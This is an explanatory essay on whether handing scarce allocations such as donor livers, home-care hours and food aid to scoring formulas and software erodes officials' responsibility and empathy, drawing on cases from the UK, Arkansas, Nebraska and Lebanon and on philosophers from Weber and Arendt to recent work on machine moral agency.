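# Does Delegating Life-and-Death Allocation to Automated Systems Erode Moral Responsibility and Empathy?

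## What it means to let a system decide who gets scarce help

An allocation decision determines who receives a scarce good. This report concerns goods on which life or health depends, such as a donated organ, hours of home care or a monthly food parcel. Hospitals, welfare agencies and aid organisations now rely partly on software for many of these decisions. Critics fear that this erodes the responsibility of the people in charge and their empathy for those who go without. Some defenders reply that software can help people deliberate, and others that people remain responsible whatever the machine does. Still others think it can be right to hand a machine a tragic choice, in which no option can satisfy all the competing moral claims.

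Until 2018, the United Kingdom offered livers from deceased donors to transplant centres by region, and each centre looked for the patient in greatest need. The national scheme that replaced this arrangement ranks most patients by a calculated benefit (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*). NHSBT, the public body that runs organ donation, defines this benefit in its policy *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) as the patient's expected survival with the liver on offer minus their expected survival without a transplant. A computer calculates it from 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor.

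Home care is less dramatic, but people's lives depend on it too. In Arkansas, Medicaid (public health insurance for Americans on low incomes) pays for attendants who help disabled and frail people eat, wash and move about. A nurse used to visit each person at home and judge how many hours they needed. In January 2016, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, the state began to set the hours with a method called Resource Utilization Groups. Seven people who later sued had been receiving 40 to 56 hours a week and lost an average of 43 percent of their services, according to *Seven Individuals with Disabilities Continue the Legal Fight* (2017), a statement from their lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas.

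Aid agencies face the same problem on a larger scale. When money ran short in 2024, the World Food Programme, the United Nations' food-aid agency, cut the number of Lebanese households on its main list from 58,501 to 25,160. *Targeting Humanitarian Aid in Crisis* (Baliki, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) reports that six months later, the households that had lost their parcels were eating less well, borrowing more to buy food, and less satisfied with their lives.

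### Degrees of delegation

Delegation means letting another person, a rule or a machine make a decision one would otherwise make oneself. How much is delegated depends on where the ranking of people who need help comes from and what anyone is allowed to do with it.

With a fixed formula, people write down the factors and cut-offs in advance and apply them to every case. In 2025, Nebraska adopted an assessment called interRAI for people with developmental disabilities. An assessor answers a long list of questions, and the resulting score places the person in a funding tier. According to Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed*, the change raised funding for about a quarter of some 3,400 people and cut it for nearly 600. One man scored 1.23, the top of the intermediate tier (0.76 to 1.23) and a hundredth of a point short of the next. His father listed 49 errors and other problems in the assessment,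 and the department corrected several answers, but the score did not change. A fixed formula can also be kept from the public. Legal Aid of Nebraska's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State* (2026) announces a lawsuit over a 35 percent cut to another man's funding. The suit alleges that the state relied on secret criteria.

In a learned prediction, people choose an outcome to forecast, and a computer sets the weights by fitting them to past records. The UK liver score works this way, and so did three of the four methods that the World Food Programme tried in Lebanon. The evaluators fitted statistical models to a national household survey, using 126 possible predictors, and then applied the models to a census of the households on the list. They still had to choose what to predict. One model forecast spending per person, another the variety and frequency of what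 a household ate, and the last a mixture of spending, food security and ability to cope with shocks. The agency's staff in Lebanon did not know beforehand which was best.

Either kind of ranking can serve as decision support, where a system informs or recommends and a person decides. Under the UK policy, the patient's surgeon makes the final decision to accept or decline a liver, but the degree of delegation varies. When the scheme offers a liver to a named patient, the surgeon may decline it but may not give it to another patient. When the liver comes from a donor whose heart has stopped, the offer goes to a transplant centre, which chooses the patient.

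In the most automated arrangement, the score takes effect without anyone reviewing it. This can be deliberate policy rather than neglect. After a judge barred Arkansas in May 2018 from using its formula, state officials asked the federal government whether they could award hours of care without it. A federal official answered that the state could not let nurses use their discretion, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. The federal government had approved the programme on the understanding that an objective tool would set the hours, so it treated nurses' judgement as something to exclude.

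Most real systems stop short of that extreme because the person who loses can appeal, but review then depends on that person asking for it. In Lebanon, about 52 percent of the excluded households appealed, and by June the agency had changed its decision in fewer than 1 percent of cases. Nebraska's legislature went further in April 2026 and required a supervisor to review any assessment that lowers a person's tier, whether or not anyone complains. In August the state also hired a consultant to review the tool itself, as Dunker (2026) reported in *Nebraska HHS hires consultant to review disability assessment tool*. A supervisor can catch an error in one person's assessment, while a consultant can examine whether the cut-offs make sense for anybody.

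### One liver, two patients

An invented example shows what remains for people to decide even when a machine does all the ranking. A hospital has one liver and two patients who could use it. Patient A would gain 9 years of life from the transplant and has waited 2 months. Patient B would gain 7 years and has waited 14 months. The hospital thinks that both benefit and waiting should count, so it uses this score:

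score = years gained + *w* × months waited

The letter *w* stands for the weight on waiting: how many years of life gained one month on the list is worth.

| *w* | Patient A | Patient B | First in line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 + 0.2 = 9.2 | 7 + 1.4 = 8.4 | A |
| 1/6 | 9 + 0.33 = 9.33 | 7 + 2.33 = 9.33 | tie |
| 0.2 | 9 + 0.4 = 9.4 | 7 + 2.8 = 9.8 | B |

A and B tie when 9 + 2*w* = 7 + 14*w*, which gives *w* = 1/6 of a year, or two months. The hospital will favour B if it thinks a month of waiting should count for more than two months of extra life, and A if it thinks a month of waiting should count for less. It can't settle this from either patient's blood tests. Leaving waiting time out of the score is also a choice, since it sets *w* to zero and gives A the liver.

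A computer could learn *w* instead, for instance by finding the value that best fits surgeons' past choices. But then somebody has decided that those surgeons weighed the matter correctly, or at least well enough to copy. Using a public survey would require the same assumption about the public. Arithmetic alone cannot determine *w*, so someone has already made a moral judgement by the time the score appears, perhaps without noticing that it was one.

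Real schemes contain numbers like these. The fourth method in Lebanon got its weights from 28 local experts and practitioners, who each listed their ten most important signs that a household needed food. The UK liver scheme puts patients with certain conditions on a separate list, ranked by waiting time rather than by benefit, and offers one liver in ten, chosen at random, to that list first. Officials based the one in ten on that group's share of new registrations, which is reasonable, but they could have chosen a different basis.

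In the Lebanese evaluation, the evaluators randomly divided households into four equal groups, applied a different method to each, and kept the 43 percent that the method ranked as most vulnerable. They also worked out how every household would have fared under the other three methods. For 61 percent of households, the result differed between methods, so whether they kept their food depended on the group they were randomly assigned to. Yet average food security and wellbeing were about the same in all four groups, so an agency that looked only at averages would have seen little difference between methods that fed different people. The experts' scoring did look worse than the other methods, because it left out more households with few possessions and led to more appeals. Agencies can use such evidence to identify a poor method, but not to decide whose hunger should come first when the methods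 are about equally good.

Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2023), in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, draw a related distinction between machines whose mistakes can do harm and machines that settle moral dilemmas. An allocation score fits both descriptions. If A would gain only 6 years, the forecast is wrong, and better data might have corrected it. If the hospital set *w* at 0.1 when it should have been 0.2, B loses the liver because of a bad judgement, even if every forecast is perfect. Improving the system's accuracy addresses only the first of these problems.

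### Responsibility, empathy and concern

Suppose the hospital sets *w* at 0.1, A gets the liver, and B dies. We now have to distinguish several things that people might mean by "responsibility". In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) follows other philosophers in separating backward-looking kinds of responsibility from forward-looking ones.

Backward-looking responsibility means being open to blame, or owing an explanation or compensation, for what has happened. One of these can apply without the others. The hospital may owe B's family a full explanation of the decision even if nobody was to blame, and it may owe them money if a clerk typed in the wrong test result. The explanation is often the first to be left out. The World Food Programme told Lebanese households by text message that it had given priority to families in dire need and that "after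 careful consideration" theirs did not qualify. The message mentioned a data collection exercise in 2023 but gave no score or criterion, and a family could not have learned from it that another method might have kept them on the list.

Forward-looking responsibility means having and taking up the duty to see that things go well. In the example, it falls to whoever should check the forecasts against what happens to patients and whoever should periodically review whether 0.1 is still the right weight. Danaher notes that forward-looking and backward-looking responsibility affect each other, since critics worry that people who use machines to shirk their duties beforehand will also escape the duty to repair the harm.

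Felt responsibility, by contrast, is how far a person regards an outcome as their own doing, whether or not it is. A surgeon may lie awake over B even though the scheme gave her no say in who received the offer, while the committee member who proposed 0.1 three years earlier may never hear of B.

Empathy also differs from concern. Empathy is sharing or grasping another's suffering, and concern is the wish to relieve it. Flatwater Free Press describes a Nebraska man of 45 who cannot speak or walk and whose breathing tube needs suctioning. His assessor marked wandering, verbal abuse and angry outbursts as "not present", and his father objected that this ignored how disabled a person must be to be incapable of any of them. (The department would not comment on individual cases.) An assessor who wished the man well could have filled in the form this way. If the father is right, the failure was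 in understanding his son's condition. An official may also understand exactly what a cut will do to someone and make it anyway, out of indifference or because the budget requires it.

### Three claims about erosion

The claim that delegation "erodes" responsibility and empathy can mean three things, and evidence for one may not support another.

Some claim that delegating these decisions leaves no one responsible. Philosophers call a harm caused by a machine a responsibility gap when no one can fairly be held responsible for it. Danaher thinks that such gaps do exist and that some are welcome when the choice was tragic. Others argue that people remain responsible for what the system does. A lawyer in the Nebraska suit put their view in legal terms: "A Medicaid agency cannot evade their responsibilities through the use of an algorithm." No experiment could settle this dispute, because it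 is about what is fair to demand of people who design, buy or follow a system. The answer depends on arguments about control and foresight, and on what the law requires.

A second claim is that people feel and act less responsible once a system stands between them and the outcome. This is a factual claim that experiments can test by comparing people who delegate a choice with people who make the same choice themselves. How agencies behave after something has gone wrong is also evidence. Critics who think programmed decisions let institutions disown suffering make this claim. Danaher, who is on the other side, accepts it in part, because delegation can lighten the burden of a tragic choice only if the people who delegate feel less responsible for it. He and the critics disagree about whether that relief is a good thing. Supporters of AI as an aid to deliberation deny that this loss of felt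 responsibility is inevitable as long as a person still has to weigh the case. Someone who holds that people stay responsible can consistently accept the second claim, and has more reason than most to find it alarming, because an official who feels no responsibility is then wrong about their own position.

The remaining claim is that people lose the capacity to judge and to care. Writers on the subject call losing the ability to judge moral matters well through lack of practice "moral deskilling". This fits the view that computing an allocation is not acting ethically, since a person who only works out scores would then get no practice in moral judgement. Supporters of AI-assisted deliberation expect a well-designed system to strengthen judgement by giving people more reasons to weigh than they would have thought of alone. The claim that people lose these capacities is the hardest of the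 three to test. An hour-long experiment can show that people feel less responsible for a choice, but not that they have lost an ability. To show that, researchers would need to observe people who had worked with a system for years judging without it, and compare the results with some record of how they, or colleagues who never used one, judged before. They would also need a separate measure of caring, since a caseworker whose empathy has dulled may still want to help.

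## The case that programmed decisions let institutions disown suffering

Some critics object to programmed allocation decisions even when the right people get the help. They think that an institution has duties to the people it turns away, and that a program lets it skip them. Their argument has five steps:

1. An institution that refuses someone help owes that person acknowledgement and an answer.
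2. A fully programmed response fixes the result before that person appears.
3. So no official has to meet the person, weigh the case or justify the result.
4. Officials who escape these tasks tend to stop regarding the result as theirs.
5. Hence the institution can cause suffering that no one in it owns.

Acknowledging someone here means recognising that this particular person has lost something that matters. Answering them means giving reasons they can understand and dispute. A response is fully programmed if recorded facts about the person determine the result and no official is allowed to change it before it takes effect.

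In a hypothetical case, a home-care office can no longer afford the 40 hours of care a woman receives each week. Under the old arrangement, a nurse visits her, decides on 24 hours and has to tell her so. When the woman asks who will turn her in bed at night, the nurse may have no good reply, but she knows that the decision was hers. Under the new arrangement, the nurse visits and fills in a form, a program calculates 24 hours, and the office sends a letter. The nurse no longer has to weigh care against money, because a committee did that two years ago when it wrote the formula, without ever meeting the woman. The clerk who answers her call has to defend a number he did not choose and cannot change. Together they have done roughly what the first nurse did, but each can say that the number came from somewhere else.

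The argument's only moral premise is the claim about what institutions owe. The others are empirical. Whether a system leaves officials any say depends on how the particular office works, and whether they stop regarding the result as theirs is a question of psychology. The conclusion is about whether people feel responsible, so it does not imply a responsibility gap, in which no one is responsible. If anything, it suggests that the institution is still responsible, since an institution can disown only what belongs to it.

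### Where the argument comes from

Most of these ideas are older than the software. In *Bureaucracy* (1921), the German sociologist Max Weber described the modern office as a hierarchy of trained officials who keep written files and follow general rules, rather than settling each matter by a separate command, as a prince might when granting a favour. He observed that such an office runs better the more completely its officials keep love, hatred and other personal feelings out of their work. But he also held, in a view the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman quotes in *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989), that a civil servant's honour lies in carrying out an order as if he agreed with it, while the leader bears a personal responsibility that he may not pass on. On this account, whoever heads the office is responsible for the woman's 24 hours.

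The political theorist Hannah Arendt doubted that there was anyone at the top to hold responsible. In *On violence* (1969), she called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody". She argued that if tyranny is government that does not have to account for itself, as political thinkers had traditionally defined it, then rule by Nobody is the worst tyranny of all, because the people it governs cannot find anyone to ask. In an essay for The New York Review of Books, she added that they have nobody to argue with or bring grievances to, and that rule by Nobody "is not no-rule". The woman in the example still loses her 16 hours, just as she would if a despot had taken them. Arendt did not mean this to excuse officials. In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, published in The Montreal Review, she criticised a widespread fear of judging others, which she traced to a suspicion that no one acts freely and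 so no one can be expected to answer for what they did.

Arendt's complaint is mainly about the people affected. Bauman looked at the officials and asked how ordinary Germans came to take part in genocide. He explained it partly by arguing that discipline replaced conscience, so that people who felt pity learned to override it. But many participants never faced a moral choice, so they had no pity to override. They wrote memoranda, drew up plans, talked on the telephone and went to meetings.

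Bauman borrows an idea from the philosopher John Lachs about what happens when one person acts through another. The person who gives the instruction never lives through the act, and the person who carries it out sees it as someone else's. This leaves "many acts no one consciously appropriates". Bauman thinks the organisers of the Holocaust understood the effect of distance. They gave up shooting people at close range partly because the men who fired could hardly overlook the connection between their shots and the deaths.

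Bauman thinks that bureaucracy's habit of treating society as a set of problems to be solved made the Holocaust conceivable and more likely, and that nothing in its rules of efficiency prevents atrocity. He denies that bureaucracy must lead to atrocity, and a home-care office has nothing like the aims of the SS. But critics of automated allocation can still use his explanation of how decent staff lose sight of harm.

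The psychologist Albert Bandura offered a more general account in *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (2002). He observes that people usually refrain from cruelty because they would condemn themselves for it. They can switch off this self-censure in several ways, three of which matter here. They displace responsibility when they treat an act as an authority's doing. They diffuse it when they decide as a group or divide a task into pieces that each look harmless. They also keep their distance from the victims, so that they never see the result.

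One of Bandura's examples is a prison guard who helped at 126 executions by strapping the condemned men's legs to the chair. "I never pulled the trigger," the guard said. At first he thought about the executions when he got home, but in the end "it was just another job". Bandura argues that disengagement comes most easily to intermediaries, who neither make the decision nor have to face the harm. The clerk on the telephone doesn't make the decision, but he has to listen to the woman. A manager who passes the formula from the committee to the nurses does neither, and can forget her more easily. Bandura also lists automation, bureaucracy and city life among the conditions that make people's dealings with each other impersonal.

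In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, discussed the large military programs of his day, such as those that selected bombing targets in Vietnam. "No human is any longer responsible for 'what the machine says,'" he wrote. Teams of programmers had written these programs over many years, and most of the programmers had left by the time the programs were in use. No one then knew explicitly what criteria a program applied, and no one dared change much for fear of breaking it. Weizenbaum thought policy makers were wrong to believe that they were still making policy.

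Weizenbaum compared this with his father's habit of ending arguments by saying "it is written". He could at least read what was written, imagine its author and disagree with that person's values, but he thought the Pentagon's systems had, in a real sense, no authors to disagree with. *The Limits of Computation*, an article on his work, treats the remark as a warning about how hard it would become to contest a computer's decision. It also notes that he drew on Arendt in his 1976 book.

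Read literally, the remark means that nobody was to blame, which conflicts with the rest of Weizenbaum's article. A few pages later he writes that computer scientists, like everyone else, are responsible for their actions and the consequences, though they may find this hard to accept when authority seems to lie with distant and anonymous forces. He more likely meant that people inside these institutions had stopped taking responsibility, and that people outside could find no one to challenge. That is close to the conclusion of the five-step argument, although Weizenbaum was writing about war, not scarce help.

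### What an institution owes the people it refuses

A hospital might reply that it owes patients only a fair decision. On this view, if it weighed benefit and waiting time properly and patient B still did not get the liver, B received everything she was entitled to.

This seems too quick. Someone who cannot find out why she lost her care cannot correct a mistake, challenge the priorities behind the decision or make sensible plans, even if the decision was right. In *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, which discusses criminal sentencing and teacher evaluation, Rubel, Castro and Pham argue that critics who look only for bias and harm overlook how algorithmic decisions can conflict with people's agency and the respect owed to them as persons. Anyone who accepts that will probably accept that the woman in the example should get an answer, but it is less clear that the answer must come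 from an official who could have decided otherwise.

Medicine is a useful test because doctors have strong views about seeing the patient as a person and also follow strict rules about priority. *Seeing the Human Being* (Amirav, 2026) argues that a clinician must see a vulnerable, suffering person before seeing any category that person belongs to. It describes Israeli emergency departments that receive the victims of an attack together with the suspected attacker. Staff treat the most urgent patient first, whatever they think of that patient. This impersonal rule leaves doctors less discretion than if they could treat the deserving first, yet Amirav presents it as a way of honouring the suspect's humanity. So acknowledging someone does not require the freedom to decide their case on its own merits.

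Defenders of rules can go further and argue that a rule adopted in public acknowledges the losers better than private discretion does. The nurse who settled on 24 hours may have given 32 to a similar client she liked more, and the two clients may never hear of each other. A legislature that debates a formula has to say openly who will lose and why. People who expect to lose can object before the rule takes effect, and afterwards they can quote it when they challenge the office. Weber listed the right to appeal from a lower office to a higher one among the features of bureaucracy, and contrasted its general rules with government by favour. The UK liver policy works a little like this, in that a patient on its separate waiting-time list can look up that one liver in ten goes to that list first, and can argue that it should be two.

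This objection shows that the argument doesn't hold for all programmed decisions, because there is a gap between its second and third steps. An institution can fix a result in advance and still justify it, both when it adopts the rule and when it meets the person affected. But this defence works only if the rule is actually public. The text messages in Lebanon did not meet that condition, and neither did Nebraska's criteria if the lawsuit's claims are true.

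Even a public rule won't anticipate every case. Legislators could debate funding tiers for months without imagining an assessor who records that a man does not wander, even though the man cannot walk. They may have acknowledged disabled people in general, but somebody still has to answer the father's complaint about his son. An appeal can do that if the official who hears it has the power to change the result and actually considers the complaint.

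### Whether officials stop regarding the result as theirs

Bandura's evidence gives this step some support. He cites studies in which people were less willing to obey orders to hurt someone as the victim's pain became more evident, and other work suggesting that even a strong sense of responsibility does little to restrain people who cannot see the harm they cause. If that holds for allocation, naming a responsible officer will not be enough when the officer sees only totals.

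Two examples of pilots illustrate the effect of distance from victims. Weizenbaum wrote of the bomber pilot who never sees the village he hits or the children who burn there. Bandura describes Thompson, a helicopter pilot who flew over the Vietnamese village of My Lai in 1968 while American soldiers were massacring its inhabitants. Thompson saw a terrified woman with a baby in her arms and a child clinging to her leg. He put his helicopter in the line of fire, ordered his gunner to shoot any American who tried to harm the family, and helped fly the remaining villagers out. "These people were looking at me for help," he explained. This is only one story, and seeing victims does not guarantee mercy, since other soldiers saw the same people and shot them.

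The argument also needs care when extended from war to welfare. Bandura's main examples are soldiers, executioners and arms dealers, who inflict harm they could avoid inflicting. When two patients need one liver, one of them goes without it, whoever decides. An official who feels less guilt about that may just be seeing the situation accurately. The argument is stronger where the shortage is someone's choice, as when a government could raise a home-care budget and does not.

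Bandura adds that good functionaries keep some sense of responsibility, since an office would hardly function without it. They feel a strong duty to their superiors but no longer feel accountable for the effects of their work. The home-care nurse might therefore fill in the form with great care, worry about ticking the wrong box and never wonder what happens to the woman at night. If surveyed, such staff would say that they take their responsibilities seriously, and their answers would not show that they had stopped feeling accountable for what happens to patients.

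Best objects in *Agency and structure in Zygmunt Bauman's Modernity and the Holocaust* that Bauman treats people as if organisations determined what they do, which leaves no room for self-determination or moral responsibility. That criticism applies if the argument is that officials must stop caring. Bauman discusses a study by the sociologist Nechama Tec of people who rescued Jews, in which class, education, religion and politics did not predict who would help. The claim that officials *tend* to disengage is compatible with this, but experiments on delegation are needed to establish how strong the tendency is and whether software makes it stronger, because neither Bauman's history nor Bandura's cases can settle those questions.

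### Whether computers make any difference

The most serious objection to this argument is that paper bureaucracies let officials disown the suffering they caused long before computers. The officials Bauman described did so with telephones and memoranda, and a clerk in 1950 could tell a widow that the regulations left him no choice. If this objection is right, critics are blaming software for a fault of large organisations, and an agency that scrapped its software would still have that fault.

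The objection is right about the history, but it doesn't show that programmed decisions are harmless, and computers might still make an old problem worse. Critics usually point to scale, opacity and apparent objectivity.

An office that works on paper needs many clerks to cooperate before it can cut help to thousands of people, and any of them may bend a rule or warn a superior. A computer program removes most of those chances to refuse, even when the cut is as large as the one in Lebanon. But a formula that applies to everyone gives critics a single target. When the judge in Arkansas barred the state from using its formula, the order covered a method that had set hours across the programme, and no court could have corrected the individual habits of a few hundred nurses as easily.

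The argument about opacity applies to some systems much more than others. Weizenbaum made an exception for programs based on a theory people can state, such as Mathlab, which did applied mathematics. Barring a programming error, a user who rejected one of Mathlab's results had to be disagreeing with a particular piece of mathematics. A funding tier with a cut-off at 1.23 is also easy to understand once the state publishes it, whether or not the cut-off is defensible.

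Learned predictions are harder to defend in this way. Latsis (2020) and a co-author, writing in The Conversation about their research on health policy, argue that experts can follow such a system's calculations without finding anything like a human justification. That may be true of the calculations, but people still chose what to predict and how to use the forecast, and they can explain those choices. The offices Weber described kept their files, including drafts, so that an investigator could later tell who had approved what. Agencies that use software can keep equivalent records of who chose each outcome, weight and cut-off, and those that don't are partly responsible for the opacity.

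Latsis and his co-author also think that AI changes who can shift the blame. In the bureaucracies that Bauman and Arendt studied, subordinates could blame the system and their leaders. Now, they argue, leaders can blame the system too, and some institutions may adopt AI for that reason. Weber's leader could then pass on a responsibility that was supposed to be his alone. This may be less new than it sounds, because Arendt had already concluded that there was nobody at the top. But a leader who says "the assessment decided" is more persuasive than one who says "my department decided", because people expect a department, unlike an assessment, to have interests. The federal official who told Arkansas to keep nurses' discretion out relied on the same contrast between human judgement and an objective tool.

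Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, explain how someone can exploit this appearance of neutrality. They imagine the head of a university department who wants to abolish a subject and has the authority to do it. To avoid a row, she hands the decision to a committee whose members she knows will vote her way, and when people complain she says that the committee decided. The philosophers call this "agency laundering", by analogy with money laundering. It requires that a person:

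- is morally responsible for some matter;
- arranges for another person, a body or a process to play a part in causing the outcome;
- presents that part as neutral, reliable or otherwise to be trusted;
- thereby obscures how much she herself caused;
- and as a result fails to account properly for what happened.

Rubel and colleagues say that laundering does not require a computer, and in their example a committee did it. An agency that uses a formula is not laundering if it publishes the weights, says who chose them and defends the results, because it has obscured nothing.

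The idea also repairs a weakness in the five-step argument, which relies on officials no longer regarding the result as their own. The head of department still regards the abolition as hers, but she stops other people from holding her responsible for it. Suppose the director of the home-care office has to save a tenth of her budget. She adjusts the formula until it produces the saving, then writes to clients that an objective assessment has determined their hours. She has publicly disowned the cut, even if she privately feels responsible for it.

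## The case that computing an allocation is not acting ethically

An honest office can avoid agency laundering, but some critics think it still falls short if it lets a program decide which patient should get a liver. In their view, working out who should get the liver is different from treating patients ethically, and the office has done only the first.

### Deciding and choosing

Weizenbaum gave this view its best-known form in his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. According to Just Tech's short summary of the book, he distinguished deciding from choosing. Deciding is computation, so a programmer can ultimately write a procedure for it. Choosing is the product of judgement, which can take account of emotions and compare unlike things without first converting them into numbers.

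The liver score uses a weight to convert months of waiting into years of life. A person choosing, in Weizenbaum's sense, would compare B's 14 months of waiting directly with A's two extra years of life.

A sceptic could answer that this person also uses a weight without knowing it, since giving B the liver implies a weight above 1/6. The distinction still holds, because a weight worked out afterwards need not have guided the choice. But people who choose without numbers still owe an explanation when similar cases come out differently. If the same person favours the patient expected to live longer in a similar case next week, the patient who loses out may reasonably suspect favouritism.

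In a passage quoted in Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024), Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, much as they can flip coins, and that some of the results may even be "correct". He thought people should still not give computers such tasks, because they would always reach their answers "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He also argued, more cautiously, that nobody should yet give computers work that demands wisdom, because nobody yet knew how to make them wise. A wise computer would meet this second objection but not the first, which still needs an account of what is wrong with the bases.

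Pope Francis (2024), in *An exciting and fearsome tool*, his address to G7 leaders, drew a similar distinction but reversed Weizenbaum's terms. He said that a machine makes a technical choice among several possibilities, using either well-defined criteria or statistical inferences. Human beings also choose, but "in their hearts are capable of deciding". Deciding in this sense calls for practical wisdom, which Greek philosophers called *phronesis*, and Francis concluded that people must always keep decisions for themselves, even dramatic and urgent ones. In his terms, ranking the two patients is a choice, and giving one of them the liver is a decision.

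In *Reckoning and Judgment*, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith called the calculative rationality at which computers excel "reckoning". He defined judgement as dispassionate, deliberative thought that is grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action and suits the situation at hand. He expected reckoning systems to change the world, but he thought nothing in AI as then conceived came close to judgement. Unlike Weizenbaum, who gave emotions a part in judgement, Smith described it as dispassionate. By Smith's definition, a surgeon who ranks A first because she is committed to getting it right, and will answer for it, has exercised judgement whether or not she feels anything for B at the time.

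Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, objects that this conception is highly idealised. She argues that it may be a suitable standard for intelligence, but that its implications for when and how people should use AI are less clear than Smith suggests. Few nurses at the end of a twelve-hour shift would meet that standard either. A hospital has to compare a system with the staff it has, and knowing that the system only reckons is not enough to determine which would do better.

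The distinction between calculation and judgement needs further argument before it counts against automated allocation. Philosophers have argued that machines lack a capacity that moral judgement requires, that machines are not moral agents, and that doctors and officials owe the people they refuse something that no calculation can provide.

### Whether anyone can write moral judgement down

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that machines lack the capacity for moral judgement. They were writing about autonomous weapons, but this part of their case would apply to any machine that faces a moral question. Danaher reconstructs their reasoning in a blog post, *Should we stop killer robots* (2015). On his account, they argue that programmers build machines out of explicit instructions, so a machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can reduce that judgement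 to a complete list of principles, which they cannot do.

Purves and his colleagues argue mainly that no such list is possible. They cite the philosopher John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code was, cases would turn up in which applying it mechanically seemed wrong. The Nebraska form's question about wandering, applied to a man who cannot walk, looks like such a case. Jonathan Dancy goes further than McDowell and thinks that moral judgement responds to the particulars of each case and does not work by general principles at all.

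Danaher is less sure that machines need a list. With machine learning, programmers supply rules for drawing conclusions from examples, and the machine derives its own principles from a large set of cases. That reply is stronger now than it was in 2015, because people discuss moral problems every day with language models that work without anyone having written out a complete moral code for them. This undermines the reason Purves and his colleagues gave for thinking that machines could not exercise judgement, though it doesn't prove that the models do. Danaher also warns against claiming that artificial intelligence can never do something, since such claims "have a tendency to be disproven".

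The argument has another weakness when applied to allocation, because the claim that no code can capture morality counts against rigid codes whether a person or a machine applies them. A nurse who filled in the Nebraska form by hand, and had no permission to depart from it, would also get 1.23. A learned system that could read the father's 49 objections might do better than she would. The argument therefore supports allowing discretion more clearly than it supports having humans decide, and many allocation schemes restrict human discretion on purpose.

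Even if machines never acquire moral judgement, they may make fewer mistakes. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20 percent of the time because he is slow and misreads the facts, and a machine with no moral judgement that picks the wrong target 5 percent of the time. If surgeons and a scoring system erred at these rates, the surgeons would send 20 of every hundred livers to the wrong patient and the system would send 5. Having someone with moral judgement make the selection would then deprive fifteen more patients of a liver that should have been theirs. Purves and his colleagues accept that machines may be better at finding out the facts and carrying out a decision, but reply that a machine would still not be acting for the right reasons.

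### Acting for the right reasons

Two surgeons might both give a liver to patient A. One does so because A will live longer with it, and the other because A is an old friend. The outcome is the same, but most people would think worse of the second surgeon. Purves and his colleagues think a machine's decisions also lack something, even when they are as good as a person's, because the machine cannot act for the reasons that make those decisions right.

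But a program has no friends to favour. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) uses this point against Purves and his colleagues, arguing that it is better to deploy a machine that cannot act for the wrong reasons than troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. Human soldiers are better in this respect only if one idealises them. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also rejects their argument as unsound. In a hospital, the same point is a reason to prefer the program wherever surgeons are prone to favouritism. The program may still be biased, because the categories of data it uses may contain prejudices, as Francis observed of software that helps judges decide on home confinement.

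It also matters whose action the allocation is. Alrawashdeh (2023), in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, distinguishes original decisions, which require independent thought, from derivative decisions, which implement them. In her example, a young woman arrives at an emergency department with chest pain. The hospital's guidelines rate patients of her age and sex as low risk, so the nurse places her far down the queue, and she has a heart attack while she waits. Alrawashdeh argues that if the guidelines were flawed, the people who wrote them are responsible, since the nurse did his job correctly. She would let computers make derivative decisions, provided each one traces back to a person willing to take responsibility for it.

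On this account, the original decision was how much weight to give waiting time, and calculating the two patients' scores only applies that decision. The committee that set the weight acted for reasons, good or bad, and so does a hospital that follows the committee. The program had no reasons, but on this view relying on it is not unethical for that reason alone, just as nobody thinks a doctor acts unethically by reading a thermometer.

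This seems to me the best reply to Purves and his colleagues, but it has a limit.

The committee had its reasons before it knew anything about B. Those reasons concern patients in general, so someone still has to ask whether they apply to her.

### Whether a system that feels nothing can value anything

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that a creature without feelings could not be a moral agent, someone who can act for moral reasons and whom others can hold responsible. Her example is the zombie, which in philosophy of mind is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences, so it cries at sad films without being sad. She thinks algorithms resemble zombies in the tasks where they replace people.

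She argues that acting for moral reasons requires valuing things, and that valuing things requires feeling. To understand what it means to hurt someone, a person must have felt pain, though not every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour. A being that feels nothing cares about nothing, so it has no reasons of its own for acting. A robot that offers to carry a person's heavy shopping is following an instruction. The strain on the person's arms is not a reason for the robot, because it has no idea what an aching arm is like.

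Véliz writes that values are "items on a list" for such a machine, perhaps ranked by a number that represents their weight. The 0.1 in the liver score fits this description closely. It records how much a committee thought waiting should matter, and the program multiplies by it without caring about waiting.

Véliz adds that a machine can pursue only proxies for what matters. A programmer who wanted a robot to avoid causing suffering might tell it not to make people cry, but would then need an exception for vaccinating children, and would never finish adding exceptions. Allocation systems also depend on proxies, such as using months on a waiting list to measure the hardship of waiting. Human officials who follow rules do too, but an official who has known hardship can notice when a proxy no longer reflects it.

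Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that a moral agent need not be conscious. A moral agent must be able to act, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality, and Semler holds that none of these capacities requires consciousness. A person can believe that Switzerland is a country without any accompanying feeling, or want a marker to write on a whiteboard without experiencing the want. If beliefs and desires can guide action without being felt, an unconscious machine could act intentionally. Semler does not claim that existing systems have moral concepts, only that lack of consciousness would not stop a sufficiently sophisticated machine from being a moral agent.

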